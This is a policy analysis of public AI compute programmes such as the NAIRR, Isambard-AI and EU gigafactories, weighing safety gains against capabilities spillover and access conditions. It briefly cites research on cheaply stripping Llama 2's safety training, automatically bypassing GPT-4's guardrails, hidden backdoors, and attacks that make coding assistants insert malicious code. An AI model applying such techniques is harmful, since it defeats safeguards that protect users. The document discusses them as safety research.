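The nearest examples concern security and trade. G42 said in late 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware to protect its relationship with the American partners it depended on for advanced chips. Access to compute seems to have influenced its behaviour, but G42 is a company in a rich country, and it gave up a supplier. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends more partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build secure data centres, with safeguards to prevent either country from overtaking the United States in compute. Those safeguards protect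 the chips and the American lead but don't require anyone to test a frontier model.

The terms of access to compute can change quickly. In January 2025, a US rule divided the world into close allies with almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries that could not buy American chips, and a large group in between. Brookings points out that none of the 18 favoured allies was African. By May, the Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule before its main provisions took effect, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). If a government in the middle group had changed its laws to improve its standing, the system it was responding to would have lasted only four months.

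Developing countries are also probably not the main obstacle to international oversight. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, compared with five statements four years earlier, and control, accountability and fair access were prominent themes, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That week, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has the most to offer in a deal that trades compute for support for oversight, but its government was rejecting international oversight.

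In November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions and objections from the United States and the European Union. The Russian news agency TASS reports that Brazil, India and China voted in favour. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing civilian AI. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, it also calls for wider access for developing countries and opposes monopolisation by a few states and companies. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

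The vote is a poor measure of attitudes to frontier oversight, since rivalry with Russia surely influenced many governments and supporting a UN discussion is much easier than accepting inspectors. Still, it suggests that many developing countries object less to rules themselves than to being left out of making them. If so, including them in the negotiations might win more support than giving them chips. Dennis and colleagues recommend including low- and middle-income countries in this way, partly because a scheme designed without them may offer the wrong benefits.

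### Power, skills and data

Chips are scarce in many countries. Brookings describes a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform, in which 1% had GPUs on their own premises and 4% paid for them in the cloud. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online services with awkward limits. Subsidised cloud time would help them straight away, because they already have the skills and an internet connection.

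A national cluster is harder to use. Only 51.5% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and countries there average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America. According to Dennis and colleagues, 37% of the region's population was online in 2023, so even a locally built model would reach only a minority. But conditions vary widely within the region, and Nairobi or Johannesburg could make good use of machines that would sit idle in much of South Sudan, where fewer than 13% of people have internet access.

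Developing countries also lose skilled people. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. More computing power might persuade some to stay, but salaries and employers matter as well. Some problems also require more data before more chips can help. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* cites a Gates Foundation report that leading speech-recognition systems had error rates below 6% in English and above 60% in Yoruba, a language with tens of millions of speakers in West Africa. More GPUs can't fix that if there are too few recordings to train on.

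The Brookings essay also finds little interest in AI safety in the region, where AI funding goes mainly to health, farming and education. A government with no frontier developers and no strong view may therefore sign an oversight agreement in return for something modest, but it would have little reason to assign scarce officials to enforce it. The essay advises African researchers to explain safety through problems people already care about, such as a teaching system that misinforms pupils.

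Dennis and colleagues would start with digital infrastructure and narrow applications for public services, which they consider useful and low in risk. A safety advocate has reason to prefer offering these even where a cluster would work, because power lines, Yoruba recordings and a clinic's diagnostic tool do much less to advance frontier capabilities than general-purpose chips.

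## How much capabilities work would public compute fund?

At its present size, American public compute can do little to speed up the largest AI companies directly. The NAIRR's entire first allocation would not have been enough to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. But academics can advance AI without training a frontier model, and Britain and the European Union are planning much larger public machines.

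### Adding up the NAIRR

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) added up the capacity of the six government and university computing resources that the NAIRR pilot offered at its start in 2024. At full speed, they could perform 3.77 × 10^18 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, about as many as 5,000 H100s. But most of them also served other sciences and had little spare capacity. AI projects received about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours (a node is one server in a larger machine). The hours CSET could match to a particular machine came to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which all six resources running at full speed could have performed in under ten days.

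The pilot's allocation was about 16% of the estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4, and about 0.6% of the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Both percentages are too high because CSET assumed that every chip ran at full speed, which almost never happens.

Summit, an old supercomputer in Tennessee, supplied 87.5% of the pilot's capacity, and the Department of Energy planned to retire it in October 2024. The other five resources together had the capacity of only about 625 H100s.

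NSF has since paid for 272 newer Nvidia chips for NAIRR projects on two Illinois machines, Delta and DeltaAI. The two machines now give NAIRR projects the equivalent of 2.6 million GPU-hours a year on A100s, the generation before the H100, according to *Investing in the Future of Research*, published by ACCESS, the NSF programme that allocates time on such machines. Voltage Park, a cloud company, is the partner that pledged a million GPU-hours, which NSF specifies are H100 hours.

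NSF announces how many projects and partners it has but not how many computing operations they use, so a current total has to be a rough estimate. The table converts the main contributions to FLOP, assuming that every chip is fully used and that an H100-hour costs $4.

| Computing | FLOP | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot, all allocations | 3.2 × 10^24 | 0.6% |
| Voltage Park's donation | 2.7 × 10^24 | 0.5% |
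| Delta and DeltaAI, one year for NAIRR projects | 2.9 × 10^24 | 0.6% |
| Nvidia's and Microsoft's $44 million in cloud computing, at $4 an hour | 3.0 × 10^25 | 6% |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 2 × 10^25 | 4% |

The NAIRR contributions total about 8% of the compute used to train Grok 4, or about 3% if the chips run at 40% of full speed. Most of that comes from the companies' cloud computing, and that row of the table would halve at a price of $8 an hour. The table also leaves out donations that are hard to convert to a compute total, such as access to machines from the chipmaker Cerebras. NSF lists the Cerebras machines at up to four exaFLOPS, more than CSET's total for the six original resources, but does not say how many hours they are available.

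*Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026) reports that the training compute of notable AI models doubles roughly every five months. If the largest models follow that trend, the compute of a fixed-size public programme would halve relative to theirs about every five months.

American public compute extends beyond the NAIRR. The Department of Energy also invited researchers to compete for time on its newest exascale machines through a separate programme (*National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*, 2024).

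### Comparing the money

The task force that designed the NAIRR proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, or about $0.43 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count reported by Tom's Hardware. The proposed annual NAIRR budget is about 0.06% of that, and Congress has not approved it.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a sense of how much 0.06% could matter. It models a frontier company that puts 50% of its compute into capabilities research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. In the main scenario, the pace of capabilities research rises with the square root of the compute it uses, and the company takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates programming to one that outperforms top human experts.

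If public compute equal to 0.06% of the company's total were added to its capabilities research, that research would have 0.12% more compute and go about 0.06% faster, so the company would finish at most eight hours sooner. A programme 100 times larger would save at most about a month. Gan's numbers are assumptions, and this calculation treats an academic's chips as a small addition to the company's own.

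### Larger programmes in Britain and the European Union

Britain's national AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips that are each about as fast as an H100, so it roughly matches the first NAIRR pilot. Its official rating of 21 exaFLOPS is more than five times the pilot's because it counts less precise operations, which chips perform faster. In its *Compute Roadmap* of July 2025, the British government promised to expand national AI computing twentyfold by 2030, to the equivalent of about 109,000 of Isambard's chips.

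The European Union and its partners have a supercomputing budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Their largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the same kind as Isambard's, and AI researchers share it with other scientists. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and a €20 billion fund to attract private investment in them.

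If those chips were only as fast as H100s, one gigafactory could repeat Grok 4's training in about 77 days at full speed, or a little over six months at 40% of full speed. Companies would share the cost and presumably use much of the computing time, so it is unclear how much of a gigafactory would count as public compute. But European advocates cannot assume, as American ones can, that their public programme is too small to train a frontier model.

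### How a small grant can advance AI

If companies adopt their ideas, academics can speed up AI far more than their share of chips would suggest. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto used two consumer GPUs to train AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current boom in deep learning. Ten years later, a group based mainly at Stanford published FlashAttention, which speeds up language models by moving less data in and out of a chip's slower memory. Companies across the industry now use it.

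A small efficiency gain can save a lot of compute because the companies' training runs are so large. If a professor uses a public compute grant to find a way to train models with 1% less compute, a developer planning another run the size of Grok 4's saves 5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the NAIRR's entire first allocation. But companies have many people looking for the same savings and might have found this one a few months later, in which case the grant would have sped up the discovery only by those months.

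*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) compared top academic papers on language processing with high-profile ones from industry. The industry papers often dealt with engineering, such as splitting a training run across many chips, saving memory and keeping the run stable, but the academic papers mostly didn't. Academics may be less interested in helping companies build bigger models, or they may have had no large cluster to try this work on. If they lacked a cluster, public compute would lead to more of this work.

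Public compute also trains people. By early 2026 the NAIRR had supported 6,000 students and over 600 research teams, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, and one of the programme's stated goals is a larger AI workforce. A student who learns to run a job on 200 GPUs gains a skill that frontier companies pay for, partly at taxpayers' expense, though many of these students will only ever use AI in biology or farming. The same skill is useful to a government institute that tests models, so the training also helps safety, but companies can usually pay more.

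### How capability spreads

Public compute can help more people reach a level that the frontier has already passed, even if it does not push the frontier forward. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain how this happens as training becomes cheaper in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2025). Better chips provide more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

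Pilz and colleagues divide the consequences into an access effect and a performance effect. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Under the performance effect, the same budget buys a better model, including for the companies that spend the most. Those companies therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, whether useful or dangerous. Smaller companies can reproduce them later, and eventually academics and individuals can too. This delay gives governments time to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA before many people have a model that could help design a pathogen.

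Public compute shortens that interval for those who receive it. Pilz and colleagues cite findings that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result in image classification every nine months, and that the GPUs used for machine learning doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. Together, these trends would halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months. A grant that gives a laboratory eight times as much compute equals three halvings, so the laboratory would reach a given level of performance about 20 months earlier than if it had waited for costs to fall. The rates for language models may differ.

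This worry is weaker if recipients can already get the capability elsewhere. A professor who can download a strong open-weight model gains little dangerous capability from a grant to train a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues' basic model leaves this out because it counts only the AI systems that people train themselves.

A grant could still pay for adapting the downloaded model. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat models with one GPU and less than $200 per model. At that price, a malicious user doesn't need a public grant. The NAIRR would also be a poor choice for such a user, since it publishes the name of every project's leader. The danger is greater for expensive modifications, such as long training on specialised biological data, and for voucher schemes with looser checks.

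FLOP is a particularly poor guide to risk in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and that similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. If the NAIRR's first allocation were split equally among 900 teams, each could do about 36 training runs of that size. The NAIRR supports protein research. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes a grant of 5,000 hours for David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for designing proteins by computer. Nothing suggests his project is dangerous, but if reviewers examined only the largest grants, they would miss a small one for a biological model.

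### What the NAIRR's users study

The NAIRR's first call, in early 2024, was for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, MeriTalk reports, and 35 projects received computing time that May. Later applicants could choose from a wider range of topics. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* lists five field-specific focus areas, only one of which covers AI safety, reliability, security and privacy.

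The number of projects has grown quickly. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, counted over 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* reports about 900 research teams and educators in the first two and a half years. NSF sorts allocations by scientific field but does not appear to have published the share that goes to safety. Computer science, for example, can include both a project to make models more honest and one to make them cheaper to train.

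The projects that NSF chooses to publicise give some idea of the range. Its two-year review in 2026 describes five:

- a model that identifies insects, weeds and plant diseases
- a model that helps plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer
- a study of how attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code
- a service for examining the internal computations of large language models
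- a simulated environment that tests whether AI can tie and untie knots

Two of the five examples are clearly about security or interpretability. The first two apply AI to farming and medicine, and probably do little for general capabilities. The knot environment measures a weakness that robotics researchers will want to fix. Antypas's slides highlight four projects, including one on hidden backdoors in models and one on the robustness of compressed models. NSF picks examples for variety and public appeal, so these shares, 40% and 50%, are not reliable estimates of how much of the NAIRR goes to safety.

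The best available comparison is older and covers grants of money rather than compute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* examined a random sample of 500 awards that NSF's computing directorate made between 2018 and 2022. It used their titles and abstracts to remove awards that weren't about AI and sort the rest by main purpose. About 10% to 15% of the AI money each year went to trustworthy AI, or roughly 18% counting projects with a partial focus on it.

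However, trustworthy AI is a broad category that includes privacy and fairness, which have little to do with losing control of a powerful system. Robustness and safety received about 6% of the money and interpretability about 2%, so a frontier safety advocate might count 8% or less as relevant. FAS also put university computing clusters under "capabilities" because they are useful for AI research in general. The entire NAIRR would count as capabilities work by that rule, whatever its users did with it.

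Somebody could produce a better figure for the NAIRR with fairly little work. According to the *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*, the programme posts every supported project's title, abstract, leader and institution. Reading 900 abstracts at five minutes each would take one person 75 hours. Two people should label the projects separately and compare their labels, using categories like FAS's plus one for projects that advance both safety and capabilities.

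They would also need to weight each project by its compute, because one large training job could use more than dozens of small safety studies. A UC Riverside Research Computing guide for staff says users can request anything from a three-month trial, with a one-page application, to training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Running 300 H100s for a month could supply about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, almost twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

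Abstracts are biased because applicants write them to please reviewers. Someone answering a call for trustworthy AI, for example, has good reason to mention trust. The programme's required final reports would be better evidence if NSF released them. NSF planned to evaluate the pilot in 2026, but only to answer one question about one priority topic, which would not show how much of the whole programme is capabilities work.

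### Is compute what academics lack?

The argument that public compute benefits safety assumes that safety researchers would do more if they had more chips. This is clearly true for some kinds of research. The National Deep Inference Fabric, one of the projects in NSF's review, is meant to let researchers look inside models with a trillion parameters and alter them. At two bytes per parameter, such a model takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes at least 25 of them. In 2024, most academics with any GPUs had between one and eight. A shared service can load one copy for many researchers, which is far cheaper than giving each of them a cluster.

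Other safety research needs little computing. Heim and Anderljung put the cost of one study of bias in GPT-3 at under $100. Even so, demand for support is high. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. It funded 60 of them. Some of the rejected projects were surely weak, and applicants may have wanted salaries more than chips, but with so many applications, a programme reserved for safety would probably find users easily.

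A CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers, published in 2023, gives reason to doubt that compute is the field's main shortage. More respondents named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra funding, and as a limit on which projects they took on. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. Most wanted grant money from the government, though many also chose computing.

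Academics and industry researchers in the survey reported similar hardware use and similar worry about being left behind. The gap between universities and the leading companies probably didn't show up because most industry researchers don't work on frontier models. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs were growing faster than their access. But most academics did not consider compute a major reason to leave for industry, which makes it less likely that a public cluster would keep them in universities.

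The survey is a reason to expect less harm from public compute, as well as less benefit. If a professor lacks students and data, extra GPU-hours will produce less research of every kind, including capabilities work. But people who already used a lot of compute worried most about getting enough and were most likely to spend extra money on it, and CSET warned that a large public programme could widen existing inequalities. These heavy users are probably also the academics whose work is closest to that of the frontier companies, so an advocate should check who wins the largest grants before assuming that the money helps the neediest.

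The survey is now old, and researchers who have since turned to large language models may answer differently. In 2024, a researcher at the nonprofit laboratory Ai2 who had used the pilot wrote in Interconnects' *Saving the National AI Research Resource & my AI policy outlook* that the NAIRR had given him useful credits to query commercial models, but nowhere near a major amount of compute. He supported the programme partly because it could help outsiders test closed models. But he worried that much of the work went to applying AI in other fields, and wanted the programme to prioritise understanding language models themselves. That would bring the NAIRR closer to what safety advocates want, but it would also support the open-source developers he had in mind, and much of their work improves models.

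### Taking chips from companies

Another argument for public compute is that a frontier company cannot use a chip that a university has. Suppose a university gets 1,000 chips that would otherwise have gone to the company in Gan's model. The company then has 500 fewer chips for capabilities research, 50 fewer for safety research and 450 fewer for serving customers. If professors use fewer than 500 of the chips for capabilities work, total capabilities work falls, and if they use more than 50 for safety, total safety research rises. At FAS's figure of 8% for robustness and interpretability, professors would use about 80 chips for safety.

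Public compute would not necessarily take chips from the richest AI companies, because the supply isn't fixed. Nvidia and its suppliers can expand production when demand rises, though it takes time, and the richest companies can outbid other buyers in the meantime. The university's 1,000 chips may therefore come from a smaller cloud provider or from next year's extra output. Companies that donate cloud time will tend to give what they can most easily spare. And if the programme is only 0.06% of the companies' spending, any slowdown from taking their chips would be about as small as the speedup from giving chips to academics.

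The argument does show that the source of the computing matters. Buying time on existing machines may displace other uses, while building a new data centre is more likely to add to the total supply.

### Why safety and capabilities research are hard to separate

All these estimates require someone to decide which projects are safety research, but safety projects often advance capabilities too. The NAIRR supports doctoral students at the University of Utah who test whether compressed language models, which need less computing to run, are accurate and trustworthy. NSF says their work may speed up the adoption of such models. The tests would make users safer if they exposed a flaw, and would lead more people to use the models if they showed them to be reliable. The project on coding assistants is also hard to classify, because its researchers had to build an attack to show that one was possible.

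Perhaps the most important example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that the raters prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method as a way to make AI follow human wishes. It also made language models much more useful, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined many language models' scores on ordinary capability tests into one measure of general capability, then checked how closely the models' scores on safety tests followed it. On several popular safety tests, including ones for truthfulness and knowledge of ethics, the more capable models did much better. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after just training a larger model. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, however, more capable models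 were more dangerous.

One proposal is for safety researchers to concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable. This helps identify which projects need public support, but not which ones will help companies build stronger models. For example, a project can make models more resistant to hidden backdoors, which scale would never do, and still make AI products easier to sell.

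Gan points out that a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but has more trouble telling safety research from capabilities research. In Gan's simulations, a regulator loses little by fixing the safety share of compute before knowing how well safety research works. The exception is when safety work also advances capabilities, because the regulator then does not know in advance how burdensome the rule will be.

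## Can conditions on access reduce the risk without spoiling the offer?

Safety advocates who support public compute can ask for conditions on who gets it and what they do with it. They worry about dangerous use, such as a project that trains a model to help design pathogens, and about dilution, where most of the compute goes to work unrelated to safety. A rule that addresses one worry can fail to address the other. For example, a strict cap on grant size might stop anyone from training a dangerous model while all the compute still went to making chatbots cheaper.

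| Condition | Dangerous use | Dilution | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| More review for larger grants | Reviewers see the biggest projects | Little effect | Teams training large models |
| Hosted models instead of chips | Owners keep the weights and monitor use | Some effect, since users mostly study existing models | People who want to train and publish their own |
| Reserved share for safety research | Little effect | Guarantees a minimum | Researchers in other fields |
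| Priority for independent evaluators | May expose dangers in companies' models | Some effect | Startups building products |
| No money until oversight is in force | No effect on individual projects | No effect | Everyone, through delay |

### Tiered access

In 2022, Heim and Anderljung proposed tiered access for the NAIRR, under which a small project would have few duties or none. Its leader might describe the planned work and sign a code of conduct, and staff would make spot checks. A large project would go through a longer review, agree on a policy for publishing and using its results, and follow the federal government's framework for managing AI risk. The NAIRR could also require outside audits or red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Another option was to give a few dozen researchers early access and pay a bounty to anyone who found a flaw.

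Heim and Anderljung chose compute as the measure because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and so have more uses, good and bad. An applicant's stated purpose is a less reliable guide, since someone could use a drug-discovery tool to design toxic substances. They did not set exact thresholds, but suggested starting from a fraction of the compute used to train the leading models, with separate thresholds for fields such as protein folding.

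Suppose, for illustration, that the NAIRR set thresholds at 0.01% and 0.1% of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP estimated for Grok 4.

| Size of grant | H100-hours at full speed | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 × 10^22 FLOP | Under 18,500 | Short description, code of conduct, spot checks |
| 5 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 18,500 to 185,000 | The same, plus a written risk assessment |
| Over 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Over 185,000 | Full review, outside testing, publication policy |

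A doctoral student wants to study how an open-weight model represents false statements, and asks for eight H100s for two weeks. That is 2,688 chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, a seventh of the lower threshold. She writes a one-page description of the project, signs the code and starts work. Staff may later check that her jobs match her description.

Another team wants 300 H100s for a month to train a language model and publish its weights. The training run would use about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so it needs a full review. Before training, the team explains which dangerous capabilities it will test for and how it will protect the weights from theft. Afterwards, outside testers examine the model. If they find nothing serious, the team publishes the weights. If they find that the model gives real help with making a weapon, the team keeps the weights private and lets other researchers query the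 model through a monitored service.

A team could get under the thresholds by splitting one training run across several small grants, so the NAIRR would have to add up everything a team receives for the same model. Thresholds would also miss the small but risky projects described earlier, since AlphaFold's training compute was about 1/500 of even the lower threshold. Reviewers would need to check proposals on some subjects whatever the size of the grant.

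Thresholds tied to the leading models also rise as those models use more compute. If that compute keeps doubling every five months, the team's 300-chip run would fall into the lightest tier after about 18 months, even though better algorithms would by then have made a run of that size more dangerous. A fixed threshold avoids this problem but covers more ordinary academic work each year. Somebody would have to revise the thresholds regularly.

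Staff also need to know what users are doing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the unsolved problems of public compute. Administrators could try to classify jobs automatically, but would have to do so without exposing researchers' work or the personal data in their experiments.

### Hosted models instead of chips

Heim and Anderljung's other main proposal, a service for querying models that stay on their owners' machines, could prevent some misuse without a review of every project. Researchers would get easy access to most models but would have to apply separately for the riskiest ones, which might come with limits on queries or modifications. The operator would watch for suspicious activity, such as a user generating large amounts of political content. Academics could also use the service to share their own models without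 releasing the weights. Heim and Anderljung suggested starting with academics' models, because companies would be harder to persuade and might want payment.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) extends the idea to all users. It would allow anonymous use of deliberately limited models for education, require registration for stronger research models, and restrict frontier models to vetted organisations and purposes.

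Researchers learn less from querying a model than from examining its internals. Reuel and colleagues cite a warning that tests based on queries alone can "produce misleading results". Companies also replace models without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat. Deeper access helps research but weakens the protection, since users can sometimes remove a model's safeguards by retraining it through the owner's service. Special hardware might let an outsider test a model without seeing its weights, but Reuel and colleagues found few working examples.

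This offer would suit professors who complain that they can't study frontier models, but it would do little for open-source developers. Howard objected to safety rules because companies would keep the full models and leave everyone else with a narrow service, which is roughly what a hosted model is.

### Reserving compute for safety research

The NAIRR pilot's first call for proposals, open until 1 March 2024, gave priority to safety research, according to Dillon (2024), in *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals*. The pilot's instructions listed testing systems, making models easier to interpret and defending them against attack among the suitable topics. Reviewers would treat other subjects, such as health care, as secondary. Projects had six months, and their leaders had to submit two short updates and a three-page final report.

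This preference applied to one round and reserved no fixed share of the machines. A later call offered 12-month awards for any of the pilot's focus areas, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* lists creating open-source foundation models for specific applications as one of those areas. The first call also required all results to be open and publishable. That is a good rule for most science, but it would need an exception for a team that discovered a dangerous capability.

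The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is much stricter with its own private cluster. Under CAIS's *New Project Approval Form*, researchers may work only on safety projects that staff have approved, and can lose access for doing anything else. The form excludes work that improves general capabilities and work that makes a model safer only by making it more capable. Full projects have no limit on GPU-hours, but their leaders must report on progress at each of three yearly review points to keep access.

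CAIS lists dozens of papers that the cluster supported. One, a broad study of the trustworthiness of GPT models, won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023. Another showed how to bypass the guardrails of GPT-4 and other systems automatically, and a third showed how to remove Llama 2's safeguards cheaply. These last two are useful safety research, but they could also help an attacker. Devoting a cluster entirely to safety therefore solves the problem of dilution, but its operators still have to consider dangerous use.

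CAIS, a nonprofit, has a cluster of 256 A100s. Running constantly, they would supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, compared with the 2.6 million that Delta and DeltaAI provide for NAIRR projects. If NSF reserved 20% of that NAIRR time for safety, researchers would get 520,000 hours, less than a quarter of what the CAIS cluster can supply. There may still be demand for the reserved time, because by September 2025 CAIS was taking new outside applications only from researchers with safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

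To reserve a share of compute for safety research, an agency would fix the percentage before inviting applications, publish a definition of what qualifies, and have people who know the field judge the proposals. Unused hours could return to the general pool after a deadline. To increase safety research's allocation, the share has to be larger than what safety researchers would have won anyway. If they would have received 8% of the compute, reserving 20% adds 12 percentage points.

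The agency should also publish how much compute the safety projects actually used. Gan notes that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, in May 2024. Gan also cites Yoshua Bengio and others, who called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Both figures are far above the roughly 8% suggested by NSF's older grants.

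### Priority for independent evaluators

Advocates might prefer to reserve compute for people who test companies' models, since frontier oversight needs outsiders who can check what developers report. But free computing time doesn't make a tester independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint testing exercises by national AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote new tests on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models itself.

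In the African projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding or access to models had at most partial independence. Adan and colleagues worked from public documents and a small sample, so they may have missed informal arrangements, but they draw a useful distinction between grants and credits. They treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider may be able to withdraw them. A professor testing Microsoft's models on credits donated by Microsoft would depend on the company whose models were being tested.

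A public programme could avoid this by guaranteeing evaluators a fixed number of hours on machines that no developer controls. The evaluators would choose what to test and how, publish without anyone's approval, and have enough hours left to repeat the tests when a new model appears. Britain did something similar in November 2023, when the government set up what is now UK AISI and promised it priority access to the national AI Research Resource. That makes the institute less dependent on companies for computing, though as a government body it still depends on ministers.

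An evaluator studying a closed model needs access from the developer as well as compute, and the developer may refuse unless the law requires it. Compute and frontier oversight therefore make each other more useful for this work, so an academic who wants to do it has a reason to support both.

### Holding back the money

A funding trigger is a clause that releases the compute money only once the duties on developers are in force. The legislature would set the money aside and name an easily verified event, such as the regulator receiving companies' first safety plans. The programme could start spending once an official certified the event. California did the reverse with SB 53, under which the duties needed no further vote but the compute had to wait for funding.

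The trigger prevents the outcome advocates fear most, in which the compute arrives and the oversight never does. But it also makes the deal less attractive to the critics, as the earlier example of a struggling programme shows. The advocates' support raised that programme's chance of passing from 10% to 50%, for an expected harm of 4.8. With the trigger, the programme can go ahead only if oversight does, which had a 36% chance. The programme's own chance therefore rises to 36% at most, and the expected harm falls to about 3.1. Because the critics are also less likely to get their compute, they now gain from the deal only if they value the compute at more than 0.23 times what they would lose from oversight, up from 0.15 times without the trigger.

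A trigger gives critics a reason to keep supporting the duties after the vote, if they want the compute more than they dislike the duties. But they could also lose the compute for reasons they can't control. If a large developer sued and a court suspended the law, professors would lose their computing time and might well blame the advocates. A compromise would be to release some of the money immediately as cloud credits and hold back the rest, though this would protect the duties less.

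### Do subsidies make developers more careful?

Cheaper compute might also encourage developers to spend more on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a model to find out when it would. Developers compete for a prize, and each buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance relative to rivals raises a developer's chance of winning, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

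Let X be the compute a developer spends on safety and Y the compute it spends on performance. Performance grows in proportion to Y^β. The odds of avoiding a disaster grow in proportion to X^α but shrink as performance rises, at a rate set by θ, which measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. Leaving out constants, the odds are

X^α ÷ Y^(βθ).

If a subsidy lets the developer double both X and Y, the odds change by a factor of 2^(α − βθ). With α and β both at 0.5, they improve by 19% when θ is 0.5 and worsen by 16% when θ is 1.5. For identical developers facing the same price, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute improves safety only when θ is below α/β. A general subsidy therefore helps if safety gains more from the extra compute than it loses from the extra performance.

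They also look at subsidies for one developer. A large enough subsidy can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer has room to be careful. Small subsidies can make disaster more likely. Helping a developer that is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually makes the outcome safer when only the winner can cause a disaster, but helping one that is only slightly more worried often makes it more dangerous, partly because the rivals cut corners to keep up.

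In the model, compute is the only input, everyone knows everyone else's situation, and no developer enters or leaves the race. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on many sets of numbers but did not prove them. Their results apply poorly to a professor with a NAIRR grant, who isn't racing anyone for the prize. They are more relevant to a European gigafactory or a voucher scheme for startups that train large models. Even there, the safest subsidy in the model creates one dominant developer, which many supporters of public compute want to prevent.

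Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer gets cheaper compute in return for committing to a certain level of safety. Such a contract would bind only those who signed it, and the richest companies, which can pay full price, have the least reason to sign.

### What the conditions do to the offer

Each of these conditions makes the offer less useful to someone whose support the advocate wants. A biologist gains nothing from computing hours reserved for safety research, and a startup founder may not want outsiders examining her model before release. Conditions can also confirm critics' suspicions. Someone who opposes frontier oversight because it would let a board decide who may build AI is unlikely to be won over by computing that a board oversees.

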